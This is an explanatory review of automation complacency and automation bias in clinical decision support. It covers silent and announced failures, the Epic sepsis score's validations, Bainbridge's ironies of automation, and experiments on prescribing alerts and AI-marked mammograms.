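# Automation complacency and clinician takeover when AI decision support fails

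## How clinical decision support works and how it fails

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, usually after the system has worked well for some time. Researchers began to study it among airline pilots in the 1980s, and it has since become a concern in hospitals that use clinical decision support. This software gives clinicians a finding, risk score, summary, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. It makes mistakes and occasionally stops working, and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the mistakes and to work without the software when it stops. Whether clinicians can do so depends partly on what the software had been doing for them and on how it fails.

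### The main kinds of decision support

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a medical image or live video. During a colonoscopy, for instance, the software draws a box around a patch of bowel lining that may be a polyp, and the endoscopist takes a closer look. A risk score turns the data in a patient's record into a number, such as a 0-to-100 score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A prescribing alert interrupts a doctor who, for example, orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy.

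The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text. An LLM can condense years of hospital notes into a one-page summary before an appointment. It can also list possible diagnoses after a doctor types in the symptoms and test results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that an endoscopist can check a flagged spot with little effort by inspecting it, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

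Decision support tools also differ in where their behaviour comes from. Most prescribing alerts follow rules that people wrote. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe such systems as predictable and usually effective at reducing error. Machine-learning tools learn associations from past cases, and often nobody can trace how they produced a given prediction. With either type, the clinician normally makes the final decision. A 2026 systematic review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, lists clinicians in this role for tools ranging from simple alerts to treatment dashboards.

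### Four stages at which automation can help

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, applies the framework to making sure that a hospital's drug orders take account of what the patient was already taking.

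For example, a 78-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, at home is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. In the first stage, software combines her prescriptions from her family doctor, her pharmacy and her earlier admissions into one list. In the second, it compares that list with the hospital's orders and finds that nobody has ordered the warfarin. In the third, it recommends restarting the warfarin and switching her antibiotic, because the one on order would strengthen warfarin's effect. In the fourth, it enters the new orders itself. In the review, this last stage falls outside the core of the job, which ends once someone has decided what to do about each discrepancy.

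The software's degree of automation is how much of this work it does. A doctor who receives only the collected list still has to compare it with the orders, and learns about the patient by doing so. If the software handles all four stages, the doctor may know little about the patient's drugs, which matters if the doctor has to take over. An error at one stage also affects the later ones. If the collected list lacks the warfarin, the comparison finds no problem, and the software makes a recommendation that fits the incomplete list but is wrong for the woman.

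### Kinds of failure

Decision support can fail in five main ways. One is a silent failure, a wrong or missing output that looks like normal operation, so the clinician has to discover it. Another is an announced failure, which is apparent when it happens, as with an outage or an error message.

| Failure | What happens to the patient on warfarin | Silent or announced | Error that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
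| False alarm | An alert warns of a clash with a drug she gave up last year | Silent | Her doctor withholds an antibiotic she needs |
| Miss | The software overlooks the warfarin and raises no alert | Silent | Nobody restarts the warfarin |
| Wrong recommendation | The software suggests twice her usual dose | Silent | Her doctor orders that dose |
| Gradual decline | The hospital's patients have grown older and frailer since the software learned its dosing, and its suggestions now run too high | Silent | Her doctor orders too much |
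| Outage | The screen shows an error message | Announced | Staff do the comparison by hand, late or badly |

*Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) adopts two types of error from aviation research, and the last column contains both. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool raised no alert, as when nobody restarts the warfarin. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output, as when the doctor orders the double dose. The paper describes an omission error on a China Airlines Boeing 747, which US investigators examined in 1985. An engine failed near San Francisco, and the autopilot compensated without alerting the crew. The pilots learned of the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into an uncontrolled dive.

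Misses are hard to see in hospitals too. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to monitor the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the gland. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another computer system, Miliard reported in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*. Doctors saw no reminder, just as they would if a patient needed no test. In a survey that accompanied the Boston cases, 93% of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, said they had experienced at least one decision support malfunction, and two-thirds said this happened every year. The survey did not measure the failure rate per alert or per patient. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of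 the same research, lists software updates, mismatched data codes and rules accidentally switched on or off among the causes.

One faulty rule can produce both false alarms and misses. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine malfunctions of both types in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*. A common cause was a list of routes that wrongly included some that don't carry a drug to the whole body, so an alert might treat a skin cream like a tablet.

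Decision support can also decline gradually without a faulty rule. Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that produced more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common. They call this problem distributional shift, meaning that the patients or data the tool is used on no longer match those it was trained on. A change of equipment can have the same effect, and they cite an eye-scan system that worked well with one make of scanner and poorly with another. Machine-learning tools often keep making confident predictions without signalling the mismatch. Rule-based alerts decline too, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflow and hospital policy among the causes.

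Designers have some control over whether a failure is silent. A tool that lacks an important test result can return a low risk score, or it can decline to give one. Challen and colleagues class the first response as an unsafe failure mode and recommend the second. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already advised that in industrial control "automatic systems should fail obviously". It also warned that a controller can hide a fault by correcting for it until the process is beyond control, as the autopilot of the 747 did two years later.

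### A weak sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis risk score that hundreds of US hospitals went on to use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not. The Epic score's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

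In practice this meant many missed cases and many false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and with the alert threshold at 6 the score missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients. The 843 sepsis cases it caught made up about 12% of these, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. All but 183 of the patients it caught received timely antibiotics anyway.

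Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A score built this way is trained to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Theirs was one of several outside evaluations of the original score, for which *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

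Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94 at Mass General Brigham's hospitals, depending on how they defined sepsis. It is less clear how well the new score predicts sepsis before doctors suspect it. Under one definition, the AUC at Mass General Brigham fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect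 sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar comparison and found only a small drop.

The second version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and this affected 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

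Sánchez argues that clinicians took so long to notice the first version's weakness because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a score's accuracy across a whole population. The Michigan figures support this. When the researchers set the second version to catch 60% of sepsis cases there, 13% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12% for the original, which had caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Still, a doctor who followed up every alert would have seen about the same proportion of false alarms from the weak score as from the much better one. Most of the difference was among patients who never triggered an alert, so someone had to count those patients to detect it.

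### Bainbridge's argument

Hospitals that rely on clinicians to make up for such weaknesses repeat an arrangement that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined in industrial plants and aircraft. In her account, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator is left to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong.

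Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and people do not closely watch equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than a person, since the monitor cannot verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

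Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner at manual control. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must respond to a sudden alarm does not have that time.

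The cases that come back to the operator also tend to be unusual. Something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Strauch, a former US accident investigator, reviewed her paper's influence in a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation* and judged the problems still unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation.

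Parts of the argument fit medicine loosely. A doctor who receives prescribing alerts still writes the prescriptions, and many radiologists who use computer-aided detection still look at every image, so neither resembles an operator watching a display on which nothing happens. The fit improves as software takes over more of the four stages. Other parts apply directly. Bainbridge noted that operators can shut down some plants when the automation fails, but someone has to keep an aircraft flying. Someone also has to keep caring for a sick patient. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would lack. Doctors who trained before AI may be in the same position, although the evidence that clinicians lose skill by using it is still limited.

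The fallback is the human work that care depends on when a tool is wrong or unavailable. A hospital that relies on it assumes that a clinician will notice the failure and that the clinician can do the work. An outage mainly tests the second assumption, since everyone can see that the tool has stopped. In a silent failure, both assumptions have to hold. If no sepsis alert sounds and so nobody thinks to examine the patient, it doesn't help that a doctor could have recognised sepsis unaided.

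## Automation complacency, or checking a reliable tool too little

A clinician can discover a silent failure only by comparing the tool's output with something else, such as the patient, the original image or the record. Bainbridge expected people to make such comparisons less often the longer equipment ran acceptably. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have since tested this in experiments.

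### What counts as complacency

Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that the definitions generally share three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

Suppose software has compiled accurate drug lists for a doctor's last 300 patients. The next patient takes warfarin, but the software leaves it off her list, and the doctor approves the list without opening her pharmacy record. The doctor was supposed to be monitoring the software, and the patient went without a drug she needed. Whether the doctor was complacent depends on how often a doctor should open the pharmacy record after 300 accurate lists, and much of the dispute about complacency is over that question.

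The definition concerns what a person does, so it separates complacency from similar things. Trust is an attitude that makes complacency more likely, but Merritt and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can draw attention away even from a tool that its user distrusts. Fatigue impairs all work, including work that does not involve the automation. Complacency also differs from laziness, because a complacent doctor may be working hard on another patient. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence justifies, and it can affect someone who has checked. A doctor who opens the pharmacy record, sees the warfarin and still accepts the list shows automation bias without complacency.

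Medical writers often use "complacency" more loosely. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), for instance, say it arises when someone wrongly assumes that a system is running smoothly, and they treat it as a consequence of automation bias. Complacency in this sense is partly a belief, which is harder to observe than whether a doctor opened a record.

### The 1993 experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

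The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

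The single-task result shows that people could see the failures. They missed them when they also had to fly an aircraft. Fatigue is a poor explanation too, since it should have affected both reliability groups.

The experiments mainly compared steady with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently unreliable. So the experiments do not by themselves show that people check a more reliable tool less. Other studies that Merritt and colleagues review suggest that they do. In one, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

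Hospital work looks more like the condition with several tasks. A nurse who receives sepsis scores also gives drugs and talks to relatives, and few clinicians only watch software. But the experiments used 20-minute simulator sessions, so they cannot show how quickly clinicians' checking declines over a year on a ward, or whether it levels off.

### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. People tend to favour the manual tasks because neglecting them soon causes problems. An aircraft soon drifts off course if the pilot neglects the steering, but usually nothing happens if the pilot fails to check the automated monitoring, and each uneventful stretch makes the next check seem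 less necessary. As Merritt and colleagues note, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that favouring the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable.

Eye-tracking studies fit this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated task. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency, so having the information in front of them was evidently not enough to make people attend to it.

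Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They argue that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. If this holds for clinicians, a hospital cannot assume that its senior doctors will check a tool adequately, or that checking will improve with longer use. Training in which the tool is deliberately made to fail differs from simple practice.

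People may still differ in how prone they are to complacency, and psychologists have tried to measure this with questionnaires. The original complacency-potential scale, from the early 1990s, had 16 statements, including one about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues argue that it mainly measures trust in particular machines, some now obsolete, such as video recorders. They wrote 10 new statements about using and monitoring automation, many describing a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people recruited online.

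The new statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring statements predicted how often respondents said they would check the automation in imaginary scenarios. The correlation was a modest 0.42 in size, so attitudes to monitoring accounted for about 18% of the variation in the answers. Both measures came from the same survey and nobody observed the respondents checking anything, so the result gives a hospital little help in predicting which doctors will overlook a tool's errors.

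### The dispute over a standard

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers must establish how much checking is right before they can show that a person checks too little. A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, because someone with three tasks cannot watch all of them continuously and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly.

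*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* addressed this problem for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculated the best one, which was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in the other conditions. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient. Their poor detection overall could therefore have had another cause, such as still learning how to divide their attention.

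Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader attack and used complacency as their main example. They argued that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that it cannot be falsified, and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. For example, if an investigator says that a doctor missed the warfarin because of complacency, and the only sign of complacency is the miss itself, the explanation adds nothing and no evidence could count against it. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers put less emphasis on inferred states of mind and study how people perform.

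Calling the behavior "complacency" also blames the person using the tool. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, cite Moray's view that the fault often lies in the tool. They had studied computer-aided detection in breast screening with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. The researchers could not attribute the increases to complacency, which sometimes occurred alongside reported mistrust of the software.

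Alberdi and colleagues describe other ways software can lead a reader to miss a cancer. If it marks many harmless spots, the reader has to account for each one and may run out of time to search the rest of the image. Or the reader may search the whole image and find a faint abnormality, but decide it is too weak to justify recalling the patient because the software didn't mark it. A more accurate tool might help in the first case, and clearer guidance on what a missing mark means might help in the second. Telling the reader to be more vigilant would probably do little good in either case.

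One reply is that an experiment can show that automation changes how much people check without establishing the ideal amount. In the 1993 study, similar people did the same tasks, and how well they detected failures depended on how steady the automation had been. Researchers can also measure checking directly, by tracking eye movements or counting opened documents, instead of inferring it from missed failures. This avoids the circularity and is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. Other researchers answered the wider criticism of "folk models" by pointing to the many experiments behind related concepts such as trust and mental workload.

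These replies successfully defend the experimental findings, but Moray and Inagaki's point still holds. Experiments can show that people check less, but calling that level *too low* requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The criticism also remains strong when someone blames a single accident on complacency.

### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation can supply a rough standard. A check is worth making when

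error rate × chance of catching the error × harm from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of the tool's errors. The harm from an error can be measured as the minutes of clinicians' work that a hospital would give up to prevent it. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, the check is worthwhile when that harm exceeds 2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8), or 250 minutes, a little over four hours. If the tool is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the harm must exceed 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. Here, unlike in the flight-simulation model, the right amount of checking depends on the tool's reliability.

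Suppose two doctors each handle 10,000 cases. Dr Lee uses the tool with the 1% error rate and checks every case. Dr Shah uses the tool with the 0.1% error rate and checks a random tenth of her cases.

| | Dr Lee | Dr Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 100 | 10 |
| Cases checked | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught, on average | 80 | 0.8 |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | About 9 |
| Time spent checking | 333 hours | 33 hours |

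Dr Shah catches only 8% of the tool's errors and would score very badly in an experiment that measured how many failures people detect. But Dr Shah's patients suffer fewer than half as many uncaught errors as Dr Lee's, and Dr Shah spends a tenth as much time checking.

Whether Dr Shah is complacent depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. If the harm is worth 1,000 minutes, each of Dr Shah's checks takes two minutes and prevents an average of 0.8 minutes' worth of harm, so Dr Shah checks too much. If the harm is worth 10,000 minutes, each check prevents an average of eight minutes' worth, so Dr Shah should check every case and is complacent not to, despite having the safer patients. Skipping 9,000 checks saves 300 hours but lets through about seven errors that Dr Shah would have caught, with harm worth 1,200 hours.

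Many errors in medicine are serious enough to pass the higher threshold. If leaving out the warfarin leads to a stroke, few people would consider the harm less serious than the loss of 42 hours of a doctor's time. A tool's good record is therefore a weak reason to skip a quick check when a mistake could disable or kill someone, though it is a much better reason when the mistake would cause a minor inconvenience.

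The calculation leaves out several things. One is false alarms, which a checker can raise by overturning correct output. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* counts them in a similar expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The 80% catch rate may also be too high. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that when highly accurate automation does fail, clinicians are less able to detect the failure. A lower catch rate makes each check less valuable, so by this arithmetic it could justify checking less, even though patients would be no safer. Doctors can also often do better than checking at random by concentrating on the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong or an error would do the most harm.

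Perhaps the most important omission is that checks also reveal how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the error rate of Dr Shah's tool rises unnoticed from 0.1% to 1%. Dr Shah, still checking a tenth of cases, will catch an average of one error in every 1,250 cases and let through more than 11 others. Dr Lee, who checks everything, would catch one in every 125. So the less a doctor checks, the longer it takes to discover that the tool needs more checking. Someone else could monitor the error rate for Dr Shah, but then Dr Shah's light checking is justified only while that person keeps doing so.

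### What researchers have measured among clinicians

Some of the most direct evidence on checking comes from electronic prescribing. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) compared simulated prescribing with and without decision support. Participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug references when they had the software. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. According to AHRQ PSNet, the participants were medical students, so experienced prescribers with real patients might behave differently. The link between checking and errors is also a correlation, and weaker students may have both checked less and prescribed less accurately.

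In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes with a device that, according to the Radiological Society of North America, uses reflected infrared light to calculate where on the screen they are looking. With AI support, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it. They also spent about a second longer on the region containing the abnormality and detected cancer more accurately.

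The radiologists searched the rest of the breast less, but this does not meet the three-part definition of complacency because their average performance improved. The danger lies in cases where the AI fails to mark a cancer. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham examined such cases, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell by 32 percentage points. Their eyes also settled less often. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this kind of effect. The 10 breast-screening readers in *Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same group, had a median of 14 years' experience.

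AI does not always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, and again at least two weeks later without them. With the boxes, they took 4.9 seconds longer per image, and the share of the lungs they looked at rose by 10.5 percentage points. This is evidence against a general tendency to check less, but it is not strong. The researchers had told the readers that the AI was only 80% accurate, which gave them good reason to check. All three read the images with boxes first, so they may have been quicker the second time because they had already seen the images. The gaze analysis also covered only the images on which a box correctly marked the nodule.

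The three radiologists differed sharply in accuracy on the images the AI got wrong. On 12 X-rays, the AI missed the nodule and marked nothing else. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without the AI's boxes and two with them, while the other two did slightly better with the boxes. The radiologist who did worse was also the fastest of the three and looked at the least lung. Twelve images are too few to say much about any one person, but an average over all three would have hidden this radiologist's drop in accuracy.

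Another weakness of eye tracking is that it can show that a reader failed to check an area but not that the reader checked it properly. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early research by Kundel and Nodine on why radiologists overlook nodules in chest X-rays. In about 30% of errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, apparently without recognising it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer but still made the wrong decision. Prescribing has the same problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after opening information that should have shown them it was wrong.

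Time spent looking at the screen can include time spent on the software's controls rather than the image. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, a small study of dental X-rays, found that dentists spent more than twice as long looking at the program's controls and lists with AI as without it. The time they spent on the X-ray itself did not change significantly.

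These experiments mostly compare sessions with a tool to sessions without it. Complacency is supposed to develop as a tool builds a good record, so a better test would follow the same clinicians for months. Participants in reading studies also tend to have no phone calls or other patients to deal with, and the 1993 experiments suggest that people check best in those conditions. Hospital record systems could help with both problems, because they log which documents each user opens. A hospital could compare how often its doctors opened the pharmacy record in the software's first month and in its twelfth. It would still need the software's error rate and the likely harm from a missed error to judge whether the twelfth-month figure was too low.

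## Automation bias in reading images and prescribing

A hospital's log can show that a doctor opened the pharmacy record, but not whether automation bias then led the doctor to give the software's list more weight than the evidence justified. Clinicians may give too much weight to a tool's diagnosis, its alert or its mark on an image. They may also give too much weight to the absence of any of these, since people often assume all is well when a tool flags nothing.

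Accepting wrong advice once does not prove automation bias, because identifying bias requires a judgment about how much weight the advice deserved. Suppose a tool reads a certain type of scan correctly 95% of the time, and a radiologist working alone is correct 80% of the time. If the radiologist cannot tell which scans the tool has misread, following it every time leads to five errors in 100 scans instead of 20. All five errors come from accepting wrong advice, but the radiologist was right to accept it. The radiologist shows bias when they accept the tool's advice even though something in the scan or the record should have persuaded them to overrule it.

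### Three routes to a wrong acceptance

A clinician can accept wrong advice without looking at any other evidence. For example, a doctor might cancel an order for a safe drug because an alert warns against it, without checking a drug reference. This kind of error overlaps with complacency, since the doctor has checked too little.

A clinician can also look at the evidence and discount it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes a mammography study in which some readers saw an ambiguous image, were reassured because the computer had not marked it, and did not call the woman back.

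A clinician may also look at the evidence without taking it in, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". For example, a doctor might skim the drug reference and miss the line that contradicts the alert. Manzey and colleagues, who studied this outside medicine, suggest that people who rely on automation put less mental effort into whatever they look at.

Researchers find it hard to distinguish clinicians who discounted the evidence from those who didn't absorb it, because both groups opened the same page and made the same mistake.

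### Faulty alerts in a prescribing experiment

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each prescribed a list of drugs for nine imaginary patients, and every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the dangerous drug for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one, creating opportunities for both an omission error and a commission error. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

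| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students withheld a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students working alone missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so correct alerts helped them a great deal. Faulty alerts made them do worse than they did unaided. When the system failed to warn of a danger, the rate of missed dangers rose by 29 percentage points, and when it gave a false warning, the rate of withheld safe drugs rose by 57 points.

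Counting every kind of mistake, including slips such as a mistyped dose, students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones. If their behaviour stayed the same, alerts would reduce total errors as long as they were faulty for fewer than roughly 40% of patients. The real threshold is probably lower, because every list in the experiment contained a dangerous drug for a correct alert to catch. Many real prescriptions contain none, and a false warning on those can only do harm.

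Lyell and colleagues' finding that students checked less when they had the software comes from a later analysis of this experiment. The system's log also helps explain the errors. Eleven of the 120 students never opened the drug reference. Many others did, but 46% of those who opened the page contradicting a false warning obeyed the warning anyway, although the researchers had told them to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

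Automation bias explains only some of these failures to benefit from looking, because people also misread reference pages on their own. Without alerts, 35% of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page about it, compared with 46% when the alerts were faulty.

The team also found that students who missed dangerous drugs had put less mental effort into the task than those who caught them, which fits the idea that they looked at the information without taking it in. It found no such difference between students who obeyed false warnings and those who didn't. Some who obeyed may have understood the page and discounted it, perhaps because withholding a drug felt safer than giving one.

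### Early studies of marks on mammograms

Some of the first clinical evidence of automation bias came from breast screening. In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues published a study of how incorrect output from computer-aided detection affected mammogram readers. According to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, incorrect output led readers to miss cancers they had identified without the software.

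Povyakalo's team published a further analysis in 2013 that separated readers by how well they could tell cancers from harmless images. Roy and colleagues report that the software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 0.016 and lowered that of the six strongest by 0.145. Out of every 100 cancers, the weakest readers found one or two more with the software, and the strongest found 14 or 15 fewer. Strong readers have more to lose because they would have found many of the cancers that the software fails to mark.

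### Right and wrong advice in Dratsch's experiment

In the best-known recent experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

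| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are so large that the advice almost certainly influenced the ratings, unless the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were far harder than the rest. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

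The experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how radiologists perform without AI. Wrong advice may have lowered accuracy, but right advice may also have raised it. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 60 percentage points. If they would have rated 50% correctly, wrong advice lowered it by about 30 points and right advice raised it by about 30. If they would have rated only 20% correctly, wrong advice did not lower it.

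The same gap in the design makes it hard to say whether experience protected radiologists from wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners when the advice was wrong, but they would presumably have done better without advice too. If, for example, the experts would have scored 85% alone and the beginners 50%, wrong advice lowered the experts' scores by about 40 points and the beginners' by about 30. Povyakalo's results make a larger loss among experts a realistic possibility, because the strongest readers lost the most there.

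Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary screening. The high error rate might have caused the study to underestimate automation bias, though, because it gave the radiologists more chances to notice that the system was unreliable.

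The effect may also have less to do with automation than its name implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. In another trial Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions from an LLM also impaired physicians' reasoning. If clinicians defer to any confident adviser, replacing the software with a second doctor would not remove the problem, although the second doctor would make different mistakes.

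### Mammograms read with and without AI

Unlike Dratsch's experiment, the study by Yan Chen's team at Nottingham compared the same readers with and without AI. They read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI missed, their sensitivity was 32 points lower with the tool. Differences in ability or difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the same people read the same images both times.

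The AI's false marks had the opposite effect to what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie reports that on the 14 normal cases the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the 10 readers marked something as suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three marks. Those marks carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have been low enough to reassure the readers.

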